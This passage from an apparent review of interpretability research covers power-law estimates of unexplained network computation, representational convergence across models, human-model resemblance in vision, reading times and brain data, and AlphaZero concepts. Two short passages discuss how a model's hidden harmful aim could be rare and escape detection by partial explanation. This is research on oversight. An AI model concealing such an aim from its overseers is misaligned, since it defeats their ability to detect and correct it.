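where *ζ*(*α*+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Word frequencies follow a similar law, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports one for the positions that a game-playing program encounters in Connect Four and Pentago.

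If researchers explain the *n* most used mechanisms, adding up the rest gives

unexplained share of uses ≈ *n*^(−*α*) / (*α* × *ζ*(*α*+1))

Halving the unexplained share of the computation takes 2^(1/*α*) times as many mechanisms. That is 4 times as many at *α* = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many at *α* = 0.1.

Michaud and colleagues use the same sum to explain why loss falls as a power of model size. If each mechanism takes up the same number of parameters, the loss above its minimum should also shrink with the exponent *α*. In six Pythia models, the exponent was about 0.083, which would make halving the remainder take over 4,000 times as many mechanisms. The table shows the share of uses that would remain unexplained:

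| Mechanisms explained | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.1 | *α* = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7% | 60% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 38% | 44% |
| 1 million | 0.08% | 24% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 12% | 17% |

The result depends heavily on *α*, which nobody has measured well. Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate it by grouping 10,000 predictions from the smallest Pythia model by the parameters they seemed to depend on. The group sizes implied an *α* of about 0.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. At 0.24, halving the remainder would take only 18 times as many mechanisms.

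The table is calculated for an endless list of mechanisms, but a real network has learned only some of them. Suppose *α* is 0.1, one network has learned a billion mechanisms and another ten billion, and researchers understand the million most used in each. They then understand 0.1% of the smaller network's mechanisms and 0.01% of the larger network's. But the share of uses that those mechanisms account for falls only from 87% to 84%, because the larger network's extra mechanisms are rarely used.

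That is encouraging for coverage, but under this model the larger network is better because of its rare mechanisms. With only its million most used mechanisms, it would be equivalent to a smaller network. Researchers who started with the common mechanisms would explain what small models can already do, and would get to the abilities that distinguish large models last. The GPT-4 result is consistent with this, since replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstruction left a model comparable to one trained with a tenth of the compute. However, researchers can't tell from the higher loss which abilities disappeared.

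### What the calculation assumes

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in separate units. They found the pattern they had predicted in small networks trained on 500 artificial subtasks, where the units were separate by design. Language models improved gradually on most tokens, over several model sizes. That could mean learning is continuous, or that most predictions depend on several mechanisms.

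If predictions depend on several mechanisms, complete explanations are rarer than the table implies. For example, if a prediction needs five mechanisms and researchers have an independent 87% chance of understanding each, they would understand all five only about half the time.

The calculation also assumes that mechanisms are independent and that each takes the same effort to explain. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy, in which some mechanisms build on others, may be more realistic. This could make the tail much easier to explain. A network may store a million birthdays, but if it retrieves them all in the same way, researchers could explain the retrieval once and look up the dates as needed.

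An SAE might also use its features inefficiently. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers features with more than one dimension, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its error by adding narrow features that each cover part of a common circle, instead of learning rare features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct properties of the data.

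This waste happens when adding features to the circle reduces error more slowly than adding rare features does. If the circle's error falls as *n*^(−*β*) with *n* features, this means *β* is smaller than *α*. A very small *α* makes the tail long but the waste less likely, so the two worries partly offset each other. The researchers don't know either exponent in real networks. When they let the points on their artificial shapes vary in distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped adding features early, so real SAEs may not have the problem.

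### Whether a full explanation can be short

Some critics think it is unavoidable that part of a large network's computation stays unexplained. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes their position that faithful explanations of a system become more complex as the system does, until the explanations are useless to people.

Most possible networks with a trillion parameters have no book-length description. At 16 bits per parameter, such a network takes up two terabytes, about two million times as much as a long book, so there are far more possible networks of that size than possible books. This doesn't rule out a book-length description of a trained network, because trained networks are far from random and many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour.

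An explanation that let someone predict everything a network does would amount to a program that could replace the network. If the explanation fitted in a book, a program that short would match the abilities of a huge model. That seems unlikely for a model that has stored millions of unrelated facts, since no rule can generate one person's birthday from another's.

Potts, who defends the field, replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic. He adds that biologists haven't given up. He grants that current approaches may fail but expects researchers to find better ones. The comparison with biology is better evidence that researchers can partly understand networks than that they can understand them completely, since biologists explain a great deal about organisms but can't predict everything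 they do.

Michaud and colleagues' reply allows the explanation to be long. If their hypothesis is right, researchers could list a network's quanta, translate them into something like computer code, and run the code in place of the network. People could read only the parts they needed, as a programmer does when fixing one fault in an operating system. The translation would still take an enormous amount of work, unless capable models did most of it.

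Explaining only parts of a network would do little to rule out a hidden aim. Suppose a harmful mechanism affects one prediction in a billion. In the quantization model with *α* = 0.1, it would rank about 18 millionth by frequency of use, so researchers who started with the most used mechanisms would have to explain about 18 million others first. They could find it sooner by comparing prompts that trigger it with similar ones that don't, which is how Ameisen and colleagues found features that Haiku had suppressed. But they would need to suspect the mechanism and have a prompt that triggers it.

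## Whether large networks converge on the same representations

If separately trained networks came to represent the world in the same way, an explanation of one would partly carry over to the others, and researchers would have much less work to repeat with each new model.

### Comparing networks that have different dimensions

One network may represent a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and nothing links the fifth number in one to the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore compare how the two networks arrange the same inputs. For each network, they calculate the similarity of every pair of inputs:

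similarity(*i*, *j*) = *f*(*i*) · *f*(*j*)

Here *f*(*i*) is the network's list of numbers for input *i*, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Each network yields a table with one row and one column per input, however long its lists are. Representational alignment is how closely two such tables agree. Researchers can compare a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model a set of photographs and the language model their captions.

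Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a common measure of alignment. For each input, researchers list the *k* most similar inputs according to each network and divide the number that appear on both lists by *k*. If three of the ten nearest neighbours of a lighthouse photograph are the same in both networks, the score for that photograph is 0.3. Researchers then average the scores over all inputs. With *n* inputs, unrelated networks would score about *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. The measure ignores the order of the neighbours, their distances and everything outside the two lists.

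### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are two sets of shadows cast by the same world. According to *some thoughts on the platonic representation*, one of the researchers has since said that the idea merely reminded them of the cave, and that they did not mean to "advocate wholesale, unelaborated Platonism".

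The paper first compares 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks had representations more like one another's than the weaker models did. But 60 of the 78 were ResNets trained on dozens of different image collections, some of them synthetic, so much of the difference in competence may come from training data rather than size.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models from three families, using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and ten neighbours. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest scores were only about 0.16, which is 16 times the chance level but means that the two models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. The paper left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major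 difference.

They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer solutions to choose from.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it. This resembles Olah's explanation for why stronger models might form cleaner concepts.
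- **A bias towards simplicity.** Large networks could fit the data in many complicated ways, but training favours simple ones, and Huh and colleagues think this bias grows with size.

They also describe what the endpoint might be. Some networks learn by distinguishing things that occur close together from things that don't. Under certain conditions, the similarity that such a network assigns to *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

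log [*P*(*a* given *b*) / *P*(*a*)]

If dogs appear in 1% of scenes but in 50% of scenes with a leash, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If every event produced exactly one image and one caption, the ratio would be the same for pictures of dogs and leashes as for the words, and both networks would end up with the same table.

*Reality and Practice* accepts the observed convergence but points out that this endpoint is a statistic of how often things occur together in the data, so it doesn't support the philosophical claim that networks are recovering reality itself. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation requires the one-to-one correspondence, which real images and text don't have. For example, no caption conveys the whole experience of an eclipse, and it is hard to draw a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues suggest that alignment may be limited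 by the information the two inputs share.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had already made a broader prediction that includes people. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a small summary of the system contains everything about it that matters far away. The second is that people's everyday concepts are these summaries. The third is that a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries.

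A gas in a box illustrates the first claim. Collisions soon erase any usable trace of where each molecule started, so a distant observer needs only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that another has its concepts. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different internal variables. Alice's variable *L* is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

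*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ given *L*) = *P*(*X*₁ given *L*) × *P*(*X*₂ given *L*)

*L* = *g*₁(*X*₁) = *g*₂(*X*₂)

The first condition requires *L* to account for everything the two parts have in common. The second requires that Alice could work out *L* from either part alone. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the molecules in two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium, the gas's temperature meets both conditions. Alice can work out the temperature from either region, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in the other.

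The theorem is that Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if hers is a natural latent. To see why the second condition is necessary, suppose Bob uses the complete state of *X*₁ as his variable. The rules allow this because *X*₁ accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Bob's variable then determines Alice's only if hers can be worked out from *X*₁. Bob could equally have chosen *X*₂, so Alice's variable must also be one that can be worked out from *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell show that an approximate version of the theorem holds when the conditions are nearly met.

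This guarantee holds only if the agents already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and some systems have no natural latent. The function that turns Bob's variable into Alice's could also be extremely complicated, so a network might contain the concept in a form that is hard to read.

### What would count against each hypothesis

The Platonic hypothesis would be weakened if capable models with different training stopped becoming more alike before their representations fully matched. Its defenders could reply that the models were too small or that their inputs contained different information. A good test therefore has to improve both the models and the captions and check whether the representations keep becoming more alike.

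The three claims of the natural abstraction hypothesis can fail separately. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes simulating a realistic system and calculating which information about it matters at a distance. The first claim fails if no small summary contains that information, and the second fails if the summary exists but people don't recognise it. To test the third, researchers would train various learners in a simulated world whose abstractions they already know. If capable learners did well there using quite different abstractions, that would be evidence against convergence.

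A missing concept is weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis. One commenter in the discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* noted that traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer by tracking an imagined island against the stars, struggle with bird's-eye charts, while Western anthropologists struggled to understand their method. A reply to another commenter argued that minds need not use all the same natural abstractions, since people who have never met snow may have no concept of it, but that two people who have the concept should not have slightly different versions of it. On this account, finding many slightly mismatched concepts would count against the hypothesis, but finding missing ones would not.

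### Correcting for width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger models can appear more alike by chance. First, many similarity measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 24 and 32 layers, this is the highest of 768 scores, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could score highly by chance.

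To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images and repeated the whole search. If *t* is the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

(score − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

or zero if the score is below *t*. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.35 with a *t* of 0.22, and a large pair scores 0.50 with a *t* of 0.40. The large pair looks much better aligned, but both have a calibrated score of 0.17.

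Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly alignment correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Positions, after the best possible rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
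| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are close | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities between close inputs only | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances between neighbours. It was proposed as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, not a refutation. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, had also seen only a weak trend with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares overall arrangement. They preferred to compare nearest neighbours because it may not matter exactly how different a model considers two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

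*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looked for shared structure on a larger scale by comparing skeletons, which are sets of links that connect all the inputs. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing skeletons mostly repeats the local measure. There were more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but no trend with model size has been established for them.

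### Larger samples and newer models

A sample of 1,024 images may also be too small to show whether two models agree on details. If it contains only a few cars, each car's nearest neighbours will be the other cars in both models. With millions of images, the nearest neighbours could be cars in the same pose for a vision model, but captions about the same make for a language model.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLlama. The overlap between the two models' sets of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the drop isn't just a result of using more data.

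Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items but a tiny fraction of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues counted the closest 1% at every dataset size, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. They therefore argue that the "local" agreement found by Gröger and colleagues is really agreement about broad categories. Among a million items, more capable language models agreed more with DINOv2 about the closest 1%, but not about the closest ten.

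Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, many of them newer. Alignment levelled off among models that beat the original study's strongest model on some benchmark. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend predicted these models' alignment worse than guessing their average. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to text prediction. They did not use new vision models, though, and leave open what would happen if both the language and vision models improved.

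A final experiment tested whether short captions were limiting alignment. A language model wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet images. Longer captions improved alignment, but the gains stopped at 100–250 words. At that point, vision and language models' agreement on the full ordering of distances was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. This is the best evidence against full convergence, because it addresses the objection that text contains too little information.

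It is less clear that vision and language models disagree mainly about details. When the researchers compared only images within a category, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the agreement among vision models. When they compared only the categories' averages, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. On this measure, vision and language models agreed about as well within categories as between them.

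### Shared training data

Models may also resemble each other because people made their training data. Koepke and colleagues are not surprised that models agree on broad categories when their images and text come from overlapping parts of the internet. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that suit the available hardware. These choices could make models alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

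Some older evidence suggests that models don't need identical training data to learn similar representations. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment that joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a small trained connection. The combined network still performed well when one network had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. But people had taken and selected both sets of photographs, so a stronger test would compare models that learned about the same events from sources without this shared human selection.

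The cause of the resemblance matters less to someone who wants to reuse an explanation, as long as future models learn from similar data.

### Translating representations and matching features

Researchers can also test whether one network's representations can be translated into another's. Koepke and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Jha and colleagues that learns to translate between models' embeddings (the lists of numbers they assign to inputs) without any paired examples. It relies on cycle consistency, meaning that translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original embedding.

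That condition isn't enough, because an arbitrary rotation followed by its reverse would also satisfy it. The translated points must also be distributed like real points in the second space. Matching the distributions can identify the right translation only if the two spaces have similar, sufficiently irregular shapes, so successful translation without paired examples would be good evidence of shared structure. Koepke and colleagues caution that results often taken as evidence of convergence, including this one, come from restricted settings. But their own experiments mostly concern vision and language, so they provide little evidence against translation between two text models.

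Two networks can also share features and still arrange inputs differently. Suppose both have one feature for topic (dog or cat) and another for language (French or English). One network stretches the topic feature to three times its length, and the other does the same to the language feature. For a French text about dogs, the nearest neighbour in the first network is an English text about dogs, and in the second it is a French text about cats. If researchers compare only the single nearest neighbour, the overlap is zero, even though they could map both features exactly from one network to the other.

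Sparse autoencoders might find such shared features. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that most alignment methods allow two representations to differ only by simple changes such as rotation and scaling. Methods that learn a dictionary, such as sparse autoencoders, assume that the shared representation is sparse, with few concepts active at once. Bricken and colleagues found fairly similar features in two one-layer transformers, but even two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different dictionaries. A poor match between two networks' dictionaries may therefore be caused by the autoencoders rather than by differences between the networks.

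### What researchers could reuse

If the same features recurred across models, researchers could describe them once and look for their counterparts in each new model. Suppose they have described a million features in one model, and 600,000 of these have counterparts in a larger model with three million. Matching and checking those counterparts would give them descriptions for 20% of the larger model's features, but they would still have to describe the other 2.4 million.

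Convergence looks most likely among models of the same kind. In the ImageNet experiment, six language models working from captions gave closely matching measures of how similar images within a category are, with correlations of 0.94–0.98 even across model families. But the share of features that models have in common may shrink as they grow, as Dravid and colleagues found for recurring neurons.

Reusing findings from earlier models would also help least with hidden aims, because an aim that one model acquired through a quirk of its training would probably have no counterpart in those earlier models.

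### Why agreement between networks isn't understanding

The overlap measure involves no human judgment, so two copies of the same network score 1 even if nobody understands either. Rotating one copy's representation leaves every similarity unchanged, so the score stays at 1, but a rotation like this removed most of the readable units from one of AlexNet's layers.

Agreement between networks also doesn't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, a puzzle from the philosophy of mind. Suppose huskies in a set of photographs nearly always appear in snow, and two networks each have a feature that responds to both. The feature could represent huskies, snow or either one, and the networks would agree in every case. The paper suggests testing how networks use their representations in tasks. In this example, researchers could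 show the networks a husky on a beach.

Wentworth makes the same distinction by separating the claim that learners converge from the claim that they converge on people's concepts. Most of the alignment tests can't separate the two, since people chose the photographs and often wrote the captions. Olah's curve predicts that beyond human level, networks will have crisp concepts that people lack. If all capable networks learned the same concepts of this kind, they would be highly aligned with one another while becoming harder for people to understand.

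## Whether larger models process images and text more as people do

Networks that agree with one another may still differ from people. A model can resemble people by giving the same answers, making mistakes on the same inputs, judging the same things to be similar, or predicting human measurements such as brain activity and reading speed. It can do some of these without the others. For example, a model and a person can both score 80% on a test while missing different questions.

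### Mistakes on the same images

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The researchers then ran 52 image classifiers on the same images and calculated error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (2020):

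error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a model agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often two independent observers with the same accuracies would agree. If the person and the model are each right on 95% of images, the expected agreement is 90.5%. If half of their mistakes fall on the same images, they agree on 95% of images and score 0.47. If none do, they still agree on 90% but score slightly below zero.

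| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152 | 1 million | 58% | 0.19 |
| ViT-S | 1 million | 58% | 0.22 |
| ViT-L | 1 million | 71% | 0.22 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73% | 0.21 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67% | 0.25 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 70% | 0.24 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |
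| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |

Within a family, larger models were more accurate, but their mistakes were no more like those people make. ViT-L was 13 points more accurate than the smaller ViT-S, but its error consistency with people was almost the same. Training data had a clearer effect than size. Across all 52 models, those trained on large datasets made significantly more human-like mistakes, although Noisy Student was a clear exception.

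CLIP came closest to people, and Geirhos and colleagues could not attribute this to one cause. Noisy Student was trained on a similar amount of data but did much worse. A ResNet-50 trained on CLIP's labels was hardly more human-like than an ordinary one, and CLIP's training method gave poor results when used with a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer. The advantage seems to come from combining CLIP's training method with a vision transformer.

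The averages also obscure a difference between the image sets. On five of the 17, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the models, and more accurate models made more human-like mistakes. On the other 12, where models surpassed people, further gains in accuracy did not make the models' mistakes more human-like.

Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that does much better than people can't score highly on error consistency, however similar its methods are. If people are right on 60% of images and a model on 90%, they would be expected to agree on 58% by chance. Even if people also miss every image that the model misses, the two agree on only 70%, and error consistency can't exceed 0.29.

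Models made mistakes much more like one another's than like people's. On sketches, ResNet-50 and the older VGG-16 had an error consistency of 0.74. Two ResNet-50s scored only 0.44 when one was trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs repainted in the style of artworks. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts, which would make networks more alike without making them more like people.

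### Shape and texture

Cue-conflict images, which might combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, reveal one such shortcut. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People average 96%, according to *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), while a standard ResNet-50 scores 21%.

That gap has largely closed for some models. Three large text-to-image generators, used as classifiers, scored between 92% and 99%. A large change doesn't require a large model, however, since adding a kind of noise used to train image generators raised ResNet-50's score from 21% to 78%.

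Models with a stronger shape bias usually make more humanlike mistakes on cue-conflict images. In *Beyond accuracy*, error consistency with people rose from 0.07 to 0.20 as shape bias rose from 21% to 81%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that models combining vision with a language model also make more humanlike mistakes on these images than ImageNet-trained classifiers do.

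But the two measures can move in opposite directions. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training on altered images raised a ResNet's shape bias but lowered its error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues studied networks trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool them. Stronger training made the networks rely more on shape, but rotating an image by 90 degrees still cut their accuracy by 50%.

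### Choosing the odd one out

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared similarity judgements instead of labels. It used 1.46 million choices from an earlier study in which people saw photographs of three different objects and picked the odd one out. The answer is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a perfect predictor could match only about 67% of their choices. Guessing would match 33%.

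The researchers calculated the similarity of each pair of images from a network's activations, took the most similar pair, and counted the remaining image as the network's odd one out. The network's accuracy on ImageNet (a correlation of 0.10) and, within families, its number of parameters had almost no relationship to how often its choices matched people's. Agreement with people varied noticeably among ResNet-50s trained with different objectives, but was similar across different architectures trained with the same objective.

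A network and a person, like two networks, may use the same properties but weight them differently. For example, a network that gives colour too much weight might group a brown dog with a brown sofa rather than with a white cat.

Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained a linear transformation of each network's activations to match people's choices and tested it on other objects. Scores rose substantially, but larger networks still had no advantage. The models trained on the largest and most varied image collections all reached 60–61.5%, even though those trained with captions had used between 400 million and 6.6 billion images. The researchers concluded that more data alone was unlikely to close the remaining gap. Networks represented animals and food well but did worse on sports equipment and royal objects, whose connections are less visible.

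Further training on human judgements can make a network match people more closely, but it can also make the network worse at other tasks. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) found this trade-off using 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. A likely reason is that choices among very different objects teach a network about broad categories, and it may lose finer distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog.

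To address this, the researchers added a second training goal that preserves the network's original arrangement of similar images. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), the resulting network matched people's judgements better and performed better on several vision tasks. So networks can gain human-like broad categories without losing useful detail, but they need training aimed at this, not just more parameters.

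### Reading times and rare words

For language, researchers can compare a model's predictions with how long people spend on each word. Surprisal expresses how unexpected a word is, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂ *P*(word given the preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/256 has 8. People generally read surprising words more slowly.

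Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, calculated surprisal with 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories at their own pace and eye movements from ten people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple properties such as word length, then measured how much adding surprisal improved the prediction. In every family, the larger the model, the less its surprisal improved the prediction.

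Larger models predict names, other nouns and adjectives too well to match how people read. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability of almost 1, so the word's surprisal is very low. People still slow down at names, perhaps because a name brings many associations to mind. In the groups of words that contributed most to the trend, surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower for the largest models than for the smallest.

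This also causes errors on other words. Suppose people spend an extra 100 milliseconds on a rare noun and 40 on a conjunction. A small model gives these words 10 and 4 bits of surprisal, so a rate of 10 milliseconds per bit predicts both delays exactly. A larger model gives them 8 and 4 bits. The best single rate is now 12 milliseconds per bit, which predicts 96 milliseconds for the noun and 48 for the conjunction. The first prediction is too low and the second is too high, even though both models give the conjunction the same surprisal. Oh and Schuler found this pattern in their data.

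Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested the explanation with four model families and four collections of reading times. The effect of model size was strongest for the rarest of five groups of words, divided by frequency. They also followed Pythia models through training. For about the first 2 billion tokens, models of different sizes gave similar predictions, and learning rarer words improved the fit to reading times. After that, the larger models kept getting better at predicting rare words, and their fit to reading times worsened fastest. The larger models also lost more accuracy on these words when the researchers hid earlier text, which suggests they were using clues from further back.

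The amount of training data may matter more than the number of parameters. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied both and found that most models predicted reading times best after training on about 2 billion tokens. Size still mattered, because a model needed a certain capacity to capture human expectations at all.

Later work has not reversed the trend for English. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out larger models' memorisation of the test passages as the cause. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) finds that the trend remains even when researchers remove those passages from the training data. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that reading times mostly follow simple statistics about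 short sequences of words. As models improve, adding the frequencies of single words and word pairs to their surprisal does more to help predict reading times, so surprisal alone seems to capture less of what slows readers down.

The main experiments used GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia models, which were trained only to predict text. The results are therefore weak evidence about models later trained to follow instructions or reason at length, because that training may change the probabilities they give to words.

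### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings seem to give the opposite result. In *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023) used recordings of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner. The researchers ran language models on the same stories and trained a linear regression to predict the activity at each point in the brain from a model's hidden state, the list of activations at one layer. In the OPT family, predictions for new stories improved by about 4.4% with each tenfold increase in parameters.

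The improvement stopped at about 30 billion parameters, possibly because the regression had too many weights for the amount of data. It used the hidden state at four time delays, to allow for the slow response of blood flow. Each point in the brain therefore needed about 28,700 weights for the 30-billion-parameter model and about 36,900 for the 66-billion-parameter model, but there were only 33,000 moments of recorded activity for training. The amount of brain data mattered far more than model size, since ten times as many stories improved predictions by 122%.

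*fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) also found the upward trend across 28 language models, and Matsuyama, Sasaki and Nishimoto (2023), in *Applicability of scaling laws to vision encoding models*, found it for vision models with 86 million to 4.3 billion parameters. The evidence on vision is mixed, though. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on more data made mistakes more like people's but did not necessarily predict brain activity better.

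The results for reading and for the brain can both hold because they use different parts of the model:

reading time = other factors + *b* × surprisal

brain activity = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

Surprisal is a single number for each word, and the regression can only rescale it. If a large model is too confident about "Presley", no value of *b* corrects this without making the predictions for other words worse. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and the regression can weight each one separately, so it can use the entries that represent a sentence's topic or grammar and ignore whatever makes the model better than people at guessing names.

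The studies also measure people's responses differently, but that probably isn't the main reason. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) used surprisal to predict brain recordings, and larger models did worse, as they do with reading times. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) also locates the resemblance to people inside the models rather than in their final predictions.

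Better brain prediction therefore shows that larger models contain more information related to brain activity, but not that they process language as the brain does. A longer hidden state also gives the regression more features to use, as it does for linear probes. Testing on new stories guards against predictions that merely fit noise, but the regression could still predict well by using a small human-like part of a mostly unfamiliar computation.

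### What resemblance adds to understanding

Familiar concepts are easier to name, and vision models whose broad categories match people's tended to have clearer features. Colin and colleagues therefore suggest training models on people's odd-one-out judgements. They found no significant relationship between clarity and whether a model relied on the same image regions as people. A model can use the same regions and still represent their contents in an unfamiliar way.

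A model can also match people's judgements without a human-like process. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe VICE, a method that predicts odd-one-out choices with about 64% accuracy, better than any of the networks they tested. But VICE doesn't process images. It learns a short description of each object from people's earlier choices, so it can't judge a photograph that wasn't part of those choices. Similarly, the models that best predict reading times count short sequences of words, which leaves out most of what a reader understands.

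Human-like behaviour still helps users predict what a model will do. If the images that people find difficult are also difficult for a model, its users can guess where it will fail. For language, such guesses should be least reliable for rare words, where large models' predictions differ most from small models' predictions and from people's expectations.

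## Concepts that capable systems have and people lack

A network that differs from people may be using concepts that people lack, but a concept that looks strange may also be a familiar one that nobody has yet located in the network. For example, AlphaZero, a chess program that learned without human games, represented king safety before anyone looked for it there.

Other concepts may be new to people but learnable. The best evidence for these also comes from AlphaZero, since four grandmasters seem to have learned some of its ideas. Concepts that people couldn't use even after a full explanation are still hypothetical. An example might be a chess concept defined as a weighted sum of a thousand properties of the board. A player could read the definition but couldn't work out the sum during a game.

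It is often unclear whether a model's surprising behavior reflects a concept that people lack or a flaw in the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of move 37 in a 2016 Go game between the program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo played to the surprise of experts. They think a general concept probably lay behind the move, but that people have yet to understand it. They also doubt that people will ever be able to reason about adversarial examples, such as a prompt in which one meaningless word drastically changes a model's response. That effect may come from a flaw in the model rather than a concept beyond human reach.

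### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, and with this search AlphaZero plays better than any person. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in a preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, explain that this makes it a good test of whether a system forms concepts people can understand even when it learns without human data and outperforms them. Image and language models might form such concepts only because they learn from data that people made, or because they are weaker than people.

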